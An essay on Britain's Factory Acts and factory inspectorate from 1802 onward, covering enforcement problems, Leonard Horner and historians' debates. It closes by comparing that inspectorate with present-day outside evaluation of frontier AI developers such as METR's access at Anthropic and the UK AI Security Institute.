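# Britain's Factory Acts and Factory Inspectorate as Precedents for AI Regulation

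## What the Factory Acts required and how each corrected the last

The Factory Acts were a series of British laws, beginning in 1802, that regulated work in textile mills and later in factories generally. They limited working hours for children, then for teenagers and women, and added rules on schooling, cleanliness and dangerous machinery. From 1833, a small factory inspectorate of salaried government officers enforced them. Some writers on AI policy now cite these laws as a model for inspecting the companies that build AI and for protecting workers whose jobs AI changes. Any such comparison has to start from what the laws required and the fact that Parliament took almost fifty years to write a limit on hours that an officer could check.

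Textile mills of the late eighteenth century housed many spinning machines under one roof, all driven by a waterwheel or, later, a steam engine. Workers had to tend the machines for as long as the engine ran, so owners wanted long days, and they gave much of the lighter work, such as joining broken threads, to children. Child labour was older than the mills. In *A History of Factory Legislation*, Hutchins and Harrison (1911) describe families in the woollen trade who set children to work at home from about the age of five, and they found no records good enough to settle whether the mills worked children harder. But the mills brought large numbers of children together, many of them without parents to speak for them. The Poor Law of 1601 directed parishes to apprentice orphans and destitute children to a trade, and parishes that wanted to avoid the expense of supporting them sent many to the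 cotton mills.

In 1784 a fever broke out in the cotton works at Radcliffe, near Manchester. The doctors who investigated could not find its origin, but they believed that crowding and excessive hours had made it worse, and they asked for shorter days, especially for workers under fourteen. The county's magistrates then resolved to refuse parish apprenticeships that required children to work at night or for more than ten hours a day. Hutchins and Harrison think this was the first attempt by a public body to limit children's hours.

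### The 1802 Act and its visitors

The *Factory Act 1802* covered every mill with at least three apprentices or twenty other workers, though most of its rules protected only apprentices. Apprentices could work at most twelve hours a day, excluding meals, and, after a short transition, could not work between nine at night and six in the morning. The master had to give each apprentice a new suit of clothes every year and lessons in reading, writing or arithmetic for the first four years, and could put no more than two apprentices in a bed. To enforce the Act, each county's magistrates were to appoint two visitors a year, normally a magistrate and a clergyman, neither connected to a mill. The visitors could enter mills during working hours and had to report in writing to the county court. Owners had to register their mills every year. The fine was £2 to £5 for breaking the rules and £5 to £10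 for obstructing a visitor.

On paper, the Act created a fairly complete inspection system, with independent inspectors (called visitors), a right of entry, a register and fines. For evidence of whether anyone complied, Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts* relies on a House of Lords committee of 1819. Magistrates in many counties appointed visitors at first, but the appointments tailed off, and those who were appointed rarely reported. Fewer and fewer owners registered, and Sir Robert Peel, the Act's chief promoter, was one of the few who continued to. The Act gave visitors no salary and did not make them answerable to anyone outside their own county.

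Innes nevertheless thinks the 1802 Act mattered, because later reformers could argue that Parliament had already accepted factory conditions as its business and had only to settle the extent and method of regulation. Some opponents still objected to the principle. In 1844 the MP Milner Gibson told the Commons that a tighter limit on hours would interfere with the workers' labour, "the only property they had to dispose of". Lord Howick gave perhaps the best answer in the same session. He accepted Adam Smith's case against restrictions meant to enrich a nation or a class, but denied that it applied to rules meant to protect workers and the community from harms that the pursuit of wealth would not prevent.

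Hutchins and Harrison doubted that there was a clear division over principle. Their main example is the MP John Roebuck, who wrote to his wife in 1838 that a Glasgow cotton mill "froze my blood", but in 1844 moved a resolution against any interference with adult hours and denied that the misery existed. In their view, Parliament never really retreated from the principle it affirmed in 1819. The Peel Web, a history site, summarises that year's law as barring children under nine from cotton mills and limiting those under sixteen to twelve hours a day. That law too left enforcement to the magistrates.

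### The 1833 Act

The preamble to section 17 of Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* acknowledges that the 1802 provisions for visitors "were not duly carried into execution", and that mill owners had evaded the law partly for lack of officers with a special duty to enforce it. The section then empowers the king to appoint four inspectors.

The 1833 Act applied to cotton, wool, worsted, hemp, flax, tow, linen and silk mills that used steam, water or other mechanical power. Lace mills were exempt. Children under nine could work only in silk mills. Young persons, meaning those aged 13 to 17, could work twelve hours a day and 69 a week, and their employers had to allow them an hour and a half a day for meals. Nobody under eighteen could work between 8.30 in the evening and 5.30 in the morning. Employers could schedule the permitted hours as they liked within the remaining fifteen hours of the day.

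Section 8 of the 1833 Act forbids an employer to keep a child between nine and twelve in the mill for more than nine hours in a day or 48 in a week, and sections 10 and 24 use the same daily limit. The Peel Web correctly gives nine hours, but the heading printed above section 8 gives eight, as does *The 1833 Factory Act*, a summary on Parliament's website. Eight is probably just the average of 48 hours over six days. An owner could lawfully work a child nine hours on five days and three on the sixth. Parliament also phased the limit in by age, so it did not cover twelve-year-olds until early 1836, and let silk mills work children for ten hours.

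There was as yet no General Register Office to record births, so the Act enforced its age limit by requiring a surgeon or physician to examine each child and certify that it had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. An inspector or magistrate then had to countersign the certificate. Children on the 48-hour week also had to attend school for two hours a day, six days a week, and could not go on working unless they brought their employer a schoolmaster's voucher every Monday. An inspector could set up a new school where he thought one necessary, but Parliament voted no money for this.

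Fines ran from £1 to £20, and the inspector or magistrate could go below £1 if the offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. Section 43 weakened these fines a good deal by limiting a person to one penalty a day for any one kind of offence. On a plain reading, an owner risked the same fine for overworking fifty children in one day as for overworking one. If a manager or workman had broken the law without the owner's knowledge, the court was to convict that person instead of the owner.

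The Act gave inspectors unusually broad powers. An inspector could enter any mill whenever it was running, day or night, question anyone there on oath, and order the owner to keep registers and send in information. He could make whatever rules he judged necessary to carry out the Act, and those rules bound everyone subject to it. He could also try cases alone and convict on what he had seen himself; the model form at the end of the Act has a space for a conviction "upon the View" of an inspector. A convicted owner could appeal only in a case of forgery. The inspectors had to report to a Secretary of State twice a year and meet twice a year to make their rules as uniform as they could. The assistants whom the government could appoint under them had much less power, and could enter the schoolroom and the counting-house but not any part of the mill used for manufacturing.

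The Act provided paid officers, which the system of visitors had lacked, but breaches were hard for them to detect. A child's nine hours and a young person's twelve could fall anywhere in the fifteen-hour day, and the machines kept running for the adults after a child's time was up. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, the inspectors found it practically impossible to check how long any one boy or girl had worked.

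### The 1844 Act

Section 2 of the *Factories Act 1844* took away the inspectors' power to act as magistrates and, with some exceptions, their power to make rules. From then on, an inspector who found an offence had to prosecute it before the local bench. Even so, *Factory Act Legislation*, another older history, judges that the Act on the whole greatly increased the inspectors' powers, and the Act's later sections support this. The assistants, now called sub-inspectors, gained the right to enter every part of a factory. Inspectors could privately question anyone who worked in a factory or had worked there in the previous two months, and could require a signed declaration. They also got a central office in London, and anyone opening a factory had to notify that office within a month, stating the kind of work and the amount of power.

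Parliament also tightened the rules for proving a child's age. Inspectors could now appoint certifying surgeons to examine children for mill work, and no surgeon with a financial interest in a factory could hold the post. A certificate from any other doctor needed the signature of a magistrate who was not a factory occupier, or the father, son or brother of one. These restrictions were evidently meant to keep people with an interest in a factory from signing false certificates. At least in its opening sections, the Act set no similar general rule for magistrates who tried factory cases, which mattered once inspectors depended on them for convictions.

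The 1844 Act limited adult women's hours for the first time. R. W. Cooke-Taylor, a factory inspector, described the new limits in a passage reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *1844 Factory Act*. Women and young persons could work twelve hours a day on weekdays and nine on Saturday. Children between eight and thirteen could work six and a half hours a day, or ten on alternate days. The Act thus lowered the minimum age from nine to eight but shortened the child's working day. Owners also had to fence dangerous machinery so that workers could not get caught in it. *Later factory legislation*, on Parliament's website, calls the Act in effect Britain's first health and safety law, since it made failure to fence machinery a criminal offence.

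The drafters addressed hidden hours in section 26, which counted the hours of every protected person in a mill from the moment the first child or young person started work that morning. If one boy started at six, the hours of every protected person there were counted from six.

### Ten hours, relays and the fixed day

The Ten Hours Act of 1847, which mill workers and their allies in Parliament had sought for decades, lowered the daily limit for women and young persons to eleven hours and then, from May 1848, to ten. The weekly limit became 58 hours, with ten on each weekday and eight on Saturday. The Act left the rest of the 1844 Act unchanged, including the legal day from 5.30 in the morning to 8.30 at night.

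The fifteen-hour period, less an hour and a half for meals, left thirteen and a half hours in which the machines could run, and the law set no limit on men's hours. An owner could therefore keep the mill going well past ten hours by staggering the shifts of the women and young persons who assisted the men, a practice known as the relay system. Leonard Horner, the inspector whose district included Manchester, counted 114 mills using it in 1849. He reported that most of them opened at 6 a.m. and closed at 7.30 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. The engine ran for twelve hours, as it had before the Ten Hours Act, and each woman was supposed to work ten of them. One woman might leave from eight to ten in the morning and another from three to five in the afternoon.

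An inspector who found women at their machines at seven in the evening could not prove an offence unless he knew where each of them had been since six that morning. Hansard records that on 14 March 1850 Lord Ashley, who led the ten-hours cause in Parliament, read the Commons a letter about a Stalybridge factory with 335 women and young persons on relays. The owner sent them out at different times of day whatever the weather, though some lived two miles away and could make no use of the break. Ashley also quoted what a mill manager had told Horner would happen if relays were lawful: "If there were twenty inspectors we could defy them all".

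The inspectors thought that section 26 of the 1844 Act made relays unlawful. If everyone's hours counted from six in the morning, everyone's ten hours of work and meal breaks would be over by 5.30 in the afternoon. Sir James Graham, the Home Secretary who had brought in the Act, confirmed this reading in 1845, and the government's Law Officers agreed. Many magistrates disagreed, and some magistrates were mill owners. Employers complained that the law differed between Yorkshire and Lancashire. In August 1848 a later Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, advised the inspectors not to prosecute over relays where they had no reason to suspect real overwork. The English inspectors replied that he had no power to suspend an Act of Parliament, and they continued to prosecute.

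Horner took a test case, *Ryder v Mills*, to the Court of Exchequer, a superior court, and lost early in 1850. Baron Parke, giving judgment, said the court strongly suspected that Parliament had meant to forbid relays. But because the statute carried penalties, the court could not punish a man on that suspicion alone. It needed "words indicating plainly and clearly" that Parliament had forbidden them. Section 26 fixed the time from which working hours were counted but did not expressly require them to run without a break.

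Ashley first proposed a clause to put those words in. A conference of lawyers concluded that no single clause would work without new rules on mealtimes, and Grey doubted that anyone could enforce a limit on hours while the fifteen-hour range remained. The government responded with the Act of 1850, which dropped the attempt to count each person's hours. Women and young persons could now work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or between 7 and 7, with an hour and a half for meals, and had to stop at 2 p.m. on Saturday. This allowed 10½ hours of work on each of the five weekdays and 7½ on Saturday, after a half-hour meal break, for a total of 60 hours a week.

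The workers thus accepted a week two hours longer than the 58 hours they had won in 1847. In return they got a rule that anyone could check by standing at the mill gate. If a woman was at her machine at half past six in the evening in a mill on the earlier timetable, the mill was breaking the law, whether or not she had been working at ten that morning. Some campaigners thought Ashley a traitor for accepting the bargain. Hutchins and Harrison, writing sixty years later, thought the importance of the fixed day almost impossible to exaggerate.

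The 1850 Act left out children, who could still work their six and a half hours at any time in the old fifteen-hour day. In 1850 the inspectors found 257 mills using 3,742 children to help the men after the women and young persons had gone home. Ashley had tried to include children in the Act, but his second attempt failed by one vote. Parliament put them on the same fixed day as women and young persons in 1853.

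### Why one law led to the next

In *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, the historian Oliver MacDonagh (1958) offered a general model of sequences like this, in which each step leads to the next. People discover an intolerable evil and Parliament passes a law against it, but the law fails because there is no one to enforce it. Parliament then appoints officers, their reports expose the law's defects, a better law follows, and the cycle repeats. MacDonagh's example was the regulation of emigrant ships, but the Factory Acts fit the model in several places. The failure of the visitors led to the inspectors. Horner recalled that the Home Secretary had asked the inspectors in the 1840s to suggest remedies for the defects of the 1833 Act, and that they had done so. Ashley then used their evidence on relays throughout his speech of 1850.

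The Ten Hours Act fits the model badly. A popular campaign produced it, and according to *Factory Act Legislation*, party politics played a larger part in its passage than in that of any earlier factory law. It also reopened the gap the inspectors thought they had closed. The model also doesn't obviously predict that Parliament would take away the inspectors' judicial power in 1844, eleven years after granting it.

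Other historians objected to MacDonagh on different grounds, mainly over whether circumstances had driven the growth of government, as he held, or ideas, particularly those of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted law and administration rebuilt to serve the general happiness. Parris (1960) opened the debate with a reply that welcomed the search for a general theory but disputed MacDonagh's. Jennifer Hart was harsher and, as Gowan recounts in *The Origins of the Administrative Elite*, put MacDonagh in what she called a "Tory school" of administrative history. Historians disagreed less about the inspectors themselves. Bartrip (1982), in *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875*, points out that Parris also gave them a leading part in making new laws. The wording of the Acts will not settle the argument about causes, since it states what Parliament enacted but only occasionally why.

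Perri 6 and Eva Heims's more recent study, *The Board of Trade and the regulatory state* (2024), offers a way to describe what was changing without first deciding what drove it. They distinguish regulatory capacity (the "brawn"), meaning the staff, expertise and legal powers to inspect and enforce, from regulatory capability (the "brain"), meaning the ability to decide what the state should regulate and to design rules that achieve it. They argue that a government can have plenty of one and little of the other. Their subject is the Board of Trade, which came to oversee railways, shipping and companies and grew from a handful of staff in 1815 to about 7,500 in 1914. The factory inspectorate belonged to the Home Office, and they think it unlikely that it served as the Board's template, so their history of the Board can't be read as a history of the inspectorate.

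The distinction still fits the Factory Acts fairly well. The four inspectors of 1833 added capacity, and so did the sub-inspectors' wider rights of entry in 1844. The problem in 1847 was mostly one of capability, because Parliament had officers in the field but gave them a limit they could not verify. If the Manchester manager was right about defying twenty inspectors, hiring more would not have solved that problem, and the redrafting of 1850 did much more than extra staff could have.

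Perri 6 and Heims also argue that officials without any formal power to make rules end up making them anyway, because their decisions in one case become the precedent for the next. They show this for the Board's railway inspectors. The factory inspectors did something similar after 1844, when they applied one reading of section 26 across most of the country, with the Home Office's approval, until an employer's case reached a superior court.

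## How the first inspectors worked and what their enforcement achieved

The government filled the four inspectors' posts of 1833 by patronage, as it filled most public offices. A campaigner for shorter hours in Birstall, Yorkshire, described Thomas Howell as a lawyer without clients, Robert Rickards as a failed merchant, Robert Saunders as an aristocrat without money and Leonard Horner as someone who simply had the right friend. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, reprints the remark and agrees that nothing about the four men suggested a new kind of public servant.

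Horner became by far the best known of the four. Martin (1969), in *Leonard Horner*, describes him as an Edinburgh linen merchant of 25 years' standing and a serious geologist. In 1831 he resigned from running the new University of London after a long fight with its professors. Friends in the governing Whig party then found him the inspectorship. He began with Scotland, Ireland and the far north of England, moved to Lancashire in 1836 when Rickards retired, and stayed until 1859.

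### Four men and 3,000 mills

Each inspector earned £1,000 a year, a large salary, but at first paid for his own travel and lodging. Horner had to visit a printer in person to get time registers made. On tour, the inspectors often dined and stayed with mill owners and borrowed their carriages, and many workers understandably concluded that the inspectors sided with the owners.

The usual figure for 1833 is about 3,000 mills, or 750 for each of the four inspectors. An inspector who visited one mill a day, six days a week, would need 125 weeks, or about 2.4 years, to visit each of his mills once, without allowing any time for court cases or writing reports. Workers counted as children only from nine to thirteen, so a child might be present for one or two visits.

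Counting the assistants (called superintendents until 1844, then sub-inspectors) greatly shortens the estimated time needed to visit every mill. Martin counts eight assistants in 1833, 15 in 1845, 20 in 1864 and 55 in 1878. Twelve men sharing 3,000 mills could complete a round in about ten months, and nineteen men could do it in six if the number of mills stayed the same. But the law kept the assistants out of the workrooms until 1844, so their earlier rounds were no substitute for an inspector's.

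The estimate of one visit a day may also be too low. According to Cawood, Horner inspected 596 mills and began prosecutions against 114 owners in his first five weeks in Lancashire. That is about twenty mills per working day, which one man could hardly have managed. Horner had five superintendents by the end of that year, but even six men would each have had to visit more than three mills a day. Most of these inspections were probably short, and many must have covered only the mill's books.

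Horner struggled to find honest assistants. He cautioned two of his first five for disobeying instructions. One had been slow to account for fines he had collected, and the other appeared to be pocketing them. Daniel Webster arrived in 1839 with a bad reputation from Saunders's district and lasted less than a year before Horner found that he had taken money from mill owners. Webster's replacement did no work and claimed two weeks' wages when he was dismissed. In 1837 Horner forbade his assistants to accept any share of a fine, and in 1844 he persuaded the Home Secretary to pay their travelling expenses. The inspectorate's budget more than doubled between 1834 and 1847, to £11,614. Some of the capacity the inspectorate gained in these years came from paying and supervising its existing staff properly.

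### Proof, magistrates and the decision to prosecute

An inspector who suspected that a child was too young had little evidence of the child's age. Horner tried height and the state of the teeth as more objective tests than a certifying surgeon's general impression. Civil registration of births began in 1837, but Horner still told his surgeons to judge age by appearance and to ask for documents only in disputed cases. Martin thinks this instruction was probably unlawful.

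Owners also had warning of inspections. Horner complained in 1838 that news of an inspector's arrival spread quickly and that offenders hid the evidence. Some of his best cases therefore depended on information from workers. In 1849 a sub-inspector visited the Bracewell brothers' mill at Earby and found nothing wrong. After an anonymous tip-off that night, he discovered under-age children hidden in the latrines. In 1844 the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, had warned the inspectors not to communicate with the workers' short-time committees.

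Inspectors often had to bring their cases before magistrates who were friends of the mill owner. In June 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths of Bolton, a firm with a good reputation as an employer, whose head he knew socially. The defendants sat beside the four magistrates in court. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technical grounds and convicted on three, imposing fines of £3 in all and 51 shillings in costs. Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840 over its employment of a child under thirteen, and produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates found the offence proved but acquitted the firm because it had not acted wilfully or with gross negligence. They fined the child's father a pound instead. That year a parliamentary committee rebuked the Lancashire magistrates and asked for a clause to bar mill owners from judging factory cases.

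This helps explain why Horner, who had a reputation for severity, kept to what Martin calls an informal principle of minimal prosecution. He dealt with missing certificates and unposted notices by extracting promises. He was readier to go to court over working hours, but usually only after persuasion had failed or an owner had broken his word. The 114 prosecutions of 1836 seem at odds with this, but Horner may have meant them as a warning to the district. He wrote that August that nothing would stop the violations but "some good examples". James Stuart, who took over Scotland, preferred to remonstrate with offenders and even lobbied Home Secretaries to reduce the penalties his colleagues had won.

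The inspectors could put pressure on manufacturers without relying on magistrates through their half-yearly reports, which newspapers reprinted and MPs quoted. The Home Office repeatedly told Horner to tone his down. In 1856 he refused to withdraw a statement that certain magistrates and manufacturers were deliberately flouting the law on fencing machinery. A manufacturers' association whose president was Henry Ashworth had already petitioned for Horner's removal. The Home Secretary had rejected the petition but reprimanded Horner for provoking it.

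### Horner's reputation

Karl Marx praised Horner for a lifelong battle against employers and ministers, and the standard picture of him is still that of a fearless public servant. The historian Robert Gray disputed this in *The Factory Question and Industrial England* (1996), arguing that Horner was more concerned with "social conciliation and negotiated accommodation of interests". Cawood replies that Horner's Edinburgh education had taught him impartial judgement, but the prosecutions of the Ashworths are stronger evidence against Gray's view than this weak reply.

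Gray's description fits Horner fairly well in his early years. In 1833, before his appointment, Horner wrote from the mills of Gloucestershire that he had never seen so many rosy-cheeked children and that interference was sure to do harm. In 1837 he still favoured relays for children and opposed a fixed legal day. He had changed his mind on both by the early 1840s, after several years in Lancashire.

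Martin makes a different criticism, that Horner was an autocrat who left few decisions to his sub-inspectors and sometimes behaved as if the Act of 1844 had not reduced his powers. The inspectorate had no official chief, and she suggests that his unofficial leadership made a poor structure work and so delayed its reform. The two inspectors left in charge during the 1860s spent years fighting over seniority, and a Home Office inquiry in 1868 found "great quarrelling and disorganisation in the office". Anyone citing the inspectorate as a successful institution has to allow for how much of its success depended on Horner.

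Much of this story also comes from Horner, through his official reports and the letters his daughter published. The inspectors' reports are a rich archive, as History of OSH's *Two steps forward, one step back* says. But inspectors had reason to report widespread evasion if they wanted stronger powers, and to report progress if they wanted to keep their posts. The reports are good evidence of what inspectors did and the obstacles they met, but much weaker evidence of how many mills obeyed the law when no inspector was there.

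### What the prosecutions can measure

Historians and sociologists have tried to learn more by studying the prosecutions. The sociologist W. G. Carson, in *The Conventionalization of Early Factory Crime* (1979), argued that mill owners' offences came to be accepted as a normal part of business rather than as real crime. On this view, the inspectors' preference for advice began a lasting double standard. Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn, in articles of 1980 and 1983, gave a more economic explanation: the inspectors rarely prosecuted because they had few staff and little money.

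The Bolton case makes scarcity a plausible explanation, because Horner prepared six charges against well-connected defendants and secured £3 in fines. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because Stuart was much less willing to prosecute than Horner, though they worked under the same Act at the same rank. Carson's explanation doesn't fit Horner well, because Horner never accepted that the offences were normal. Martin suggests that Horner would probably have gone to court more often if the law had been tighter, which makes bad drafting and biased magistrates a third cause. Any of the three would lead to few prosecutions, so counting cases can't distinguish between them.

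Scholars then debated the cases that did reach court. A. E. Peacock (1984), in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts, 1833–55*, argued that prosecution had worked. Bartrip (1985), in *Success or failure?*, challenged him, and Nardinelli (1985), in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*, suggested his own explanation. Peacock (1985), in *Factory Act Prosecutions*, responded by asking whether a "hidden consensus" lay behind the record. The dispute was about conviction rates and penalties, neither of which is a simple measure of success.

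A high conviction rate does not show that a law is well enforced, because it leaves out offenders who are never prosecuted. Suppose a hundred owners break the law and an inspector prosecutes the ten against whom he has solid evidence. If he wins nine cases, his conviction rate is 90 per cent, but 91 of the hundred offenders have escaped conviction. If he brings only his five safest cases, the rate may rise to 100 per cent while enforcement gets worse. Rates also varied with the magistrates and the issue. Horner said in 1849 that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions.

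Fines were a weak deterrent mainly because an owner was unlikely to be caught and because the 1833 Act did not multiply the fine by the number of children. Cawood says that for the Ashworths it was cheaper to pay the fines and go on employing children. But £1 was not trivial compared with one child's pay. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) uses the wage books of Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire to show that the mill paid part-time child workers 1s 3d a week in 1851. A £1 fine therefore equalled sixteen weeks' wages for one of them.

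### Did the law reduce child labour?

According to the factory inspectors' returns, the number of children under thirteen in textile factories fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, and their share of the workforce fell from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent. The inspectors began enforcing the Act only after the 1835 count, so enforcement may explain the fall.

In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), the economic historian Clark Nardinelli nevertheless attributed the long decline in child labour mainly to technology, which reduced employers' demand for children, and rising incomes, which made families less willing to send them, rather than to the law (a conclusion repeated in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4165*, 2023). Some of the timing supports him. In *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, Galbi (1994) found that the children's share in cotton mills had fallen significantly before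 the law was effective. He attributes this to the growth of an adult workforce with factory experience, which the first mills had lacked. The share also rose again later, under stricter laws. In a series by S. J. Chapman, cited by the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, it fell from 13.4 per cent in 1835 to 4.7 in 1838, was 4.6 in 1850 and rose to 10.4 by 1869.

The technological explanation works less well for the sudden drop after 1835. Nardinelli estimated cautiously that children made up about 14 per cent of workers in steam-powered mills and 21 per cent in water-powered ones. If every water mill had switched to steam, the overall share would have fallen from 15.9 to 14 per cent, or about two points. He thought the true gap was wider, but even if every mill had matched Manchester's share of 11 per cent, the fall would have been about five points. The returns show a fall of eight points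 in three years. Newer spinning machines may account for some of the rest, but the start of enforcement is the obvious candidate for a good part of it.

Some of the drop in the number of children recorded may not have been real. Before the Act took effect, owners had no reason to hide children and perhaps a reason to exaggerate their number, since Parliament hesitated to restrict an industry that seemed to depend on them. Afterwards, a twelve-year-old whom a surgeon passed as thirteen was no longer counted as a child but still worked in the mill.

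You and Tertzakian tested the official numbers against the mills' own records. They searched the 1851 census for children named in the age certificates and school registers of Quarry Bank and of the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire, and found 184. The census listed 116 as cotton workers and nearly all the others as scholars, so it missed about a third of these working children. After correcting for this undercount in cotton alone, they estimate that the textile industries employed 58,000 children under thirteen in 1851, and they conclude that the steep fall after 1833 did not happen.

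That conclusion probably goes too far. The census recorded people's trades wherever they worked, so its textile workers could include children winding yarn at home, while the inspectors counted only those in factories. The Strutts' own staff figures avoid this problem and show no steady decline. Children made up 17.9 per cent of their workforce in 1838, 22 per cent in 1841 and 11.5 per cent in 1844. But the series begins in 1838, after the drop in question, and covers only one unusually large firm. The study better supports a narrower claim, that children remained an important part of the factory workforce into the 1850s.

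Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, objected to Nardinelli's theory itself, which treated child labour as a sensible response by families to the opportunities they had. She asked how far a model built on individual choice could explain decisions that sent young children into appalling workplaces. On her evidence from working-class autobiographies, child labour intensified between the 1790s and the 1850s, partly because fathers' earnings were insecure.

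Most of this debate relies on counts of children employed, although the 1833 Act mainly aimed to shorten their hours. A ten-year-old who went from twelve hours a day to nine in the 1830s, or to six and a half after 1844, counts as one child worker before and after. School registers at Quarry Bank and the Strutt mills show that at least two large firms ran the part-time system Parliament had prescribed. The law may have made a large difference to the children there that employment totals do not measure.

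A cleaner test would compare the regulated mills with similar mills that the law left alone, but there were none, because the Act applied to the main textile trades across the country at once. Parliament exempted silk mills from most of the limits on children's work, very likely because silk had the largest proportion of children in its workforce. Comparing silk with cotton would therefore mix the effect of the law with the effect of silk's greater reliance on children.

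### Did the large mills gain?

*Factory Regulation* (Marvel 1977) argued that the 1833 Act gave large steam-powered mills an advantage over small water-powered ones. Water-powered mills lost time when rivers ran too low to turn their wheels, and made it up with very long days when the water returned. They also employed proportionately more children. Limiting children's hours would therefore cost them more than it cost their steam-powered rivals. If the large owners wanted the law for that reason, the Factory Acts would be an early case of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is supposed to control.

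The difference in costs is credible. Nardinelli cites district returns in which the proportion of children was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water mills than in steam mills. But the decline of small water mills after 1833 proves little, since *The Industrial Revolution* says larger mills were already driving them out of business. Some water mills also belonged to large firms. Quarry Bank and the Strutt mills ran on water and employed many children, and their owners were two of the largest cotton firms in Britain.

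The politics also fit poorly with the idea of capture. In 1836 the President of the Board of Trade, under pressure from manufacturers, introduced a bill to replace the 1833 Act. It passed its second reading by two votes, and the government dropped it. If large owners had obtained the Act to damage their competitors, they would probably have defended it, though a full test would require knowing which manufacturers lobbied and how they powered their mills. Horner also did not obviously go easy on big firms. Henry Ashworth wrote in 1836 that in the towns where Horner imposed fines, "even the most respectable do not escape".

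According to Martin, some lace and hosiery makers asked to be included when Parliament extended the Factory Acts from the 1860s, because they thought that only a common rule could guarantee fair competition. Owners who already kept reasonable hours had good reason to want inspectors to visit their competitors.

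## Factory inspection as a model for inspecting AI developers

The history of the factory inspectorate could support three claims about AI: that rules need inspectors, that a small inspectorate can grow, and that inspectors' findings can improve later laws. Few writers on AI policy have used the Factory Acts to argue for any of these claims, and most who mention the Acts do so only in passing.

*How Lessons from the Past can Help us Navigate the Digital Revolution*, from the British standards body BSI, cites the 1833 Act as a precedent for keeping technological progress from harming people, but does not discuss the inspectors. You On AI Field Guide's *What the Industrial Revolution Teaches About AI Transitions* counts 48 years from the invention of the power loom in 1785 to the 1833 Act, and calls the gap a measure of institutional failure. That count is questionable because children under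 nine were banned from cotton mills in 1819.

Other writers refer only to industrial-era rules in general. *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, by the legal scholars Black and Murray (2019), gives the rise of occupational safety law one sentence and bases its argument on roads, radio and telephones. In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, Tom Wheeler argues that effective regulation has dealt with a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. The 1844 Factory Act doesn't fit that claim very well, because it required owners to fence their machines.

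The historical record supports the three claims better than these writers do. The unpaid visitors of 1802 failed, whereas salaried inspectors made some progress. The inspectorate also grew well beyond textiles. Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)* lists five Acts between 1844 and 1871 that enlarged it, before the Act of 1878 brought almost all manufacturing within the law. MacDonagh's model describes how officers' reports can lead to better statutes. Whether any of this applies to AI depends on how closely AI oversight resembles factory inspection.

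### Who inspects AI developers now

By late 2026 several bodies were examining frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Britain's state-run AI Security Institute tested models. In October Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access much like an employee's. In November OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed to admit four outside organisations on narrower terms. The European Commission had been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August.

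| | Inspectors of 1833 | UK AI Security Institute | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays them | The state | The state | METR | Their own organisations | The EU |
| Who chooses them | The government | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI | The EU |
| Right of entry | Any mill, whenever it was running | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement, within a set scope | Legal power to evaluate models |
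| Power to penalise | Fines | None | None | None | Fines and limits on market access |
| Duty to publish | Reports twice a year | Often keeps results private | Publishes, subject to redaction | Publish, subject to redaction | Public reports on how the Act is working |
| Route to the legislature | Through the Home Secretary | Through ministers | Informal | Informal | Proposes EU laws itself |

The British institute resembles the factory inspectorate in its funding and appointments but has much weaker powers. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), by January 2025 the institute had £100 million of public money, had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had tested 16 models, at least three before release. But it relied on the companies' consent. The government had asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained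 model, and dropped the request when the companies resisted. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". American policy has stayed voluntary too. A paper from the Hoover Institution describes an executive order of June 2026 that lets developers share models with federal evaluators but says it must not be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

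METR's staff at Anthropic are embedded evaluators, outside assessors with staff-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six of them and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was based only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic redacted nothing.

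When METR got wider access, Anthropic also had much more material to remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disagree in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but argued that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Horner's superiors also wanted milder reports, but they worked for the Home Office rather than for the mills he inspected.

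A month before Anthropic announced these terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The point about social ties is the weakest, since Horner knew Henry Ashworth socially and prosecuted his firm twice. The point about revocable authority is much stronger, because manufacturers could not remove Horner, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

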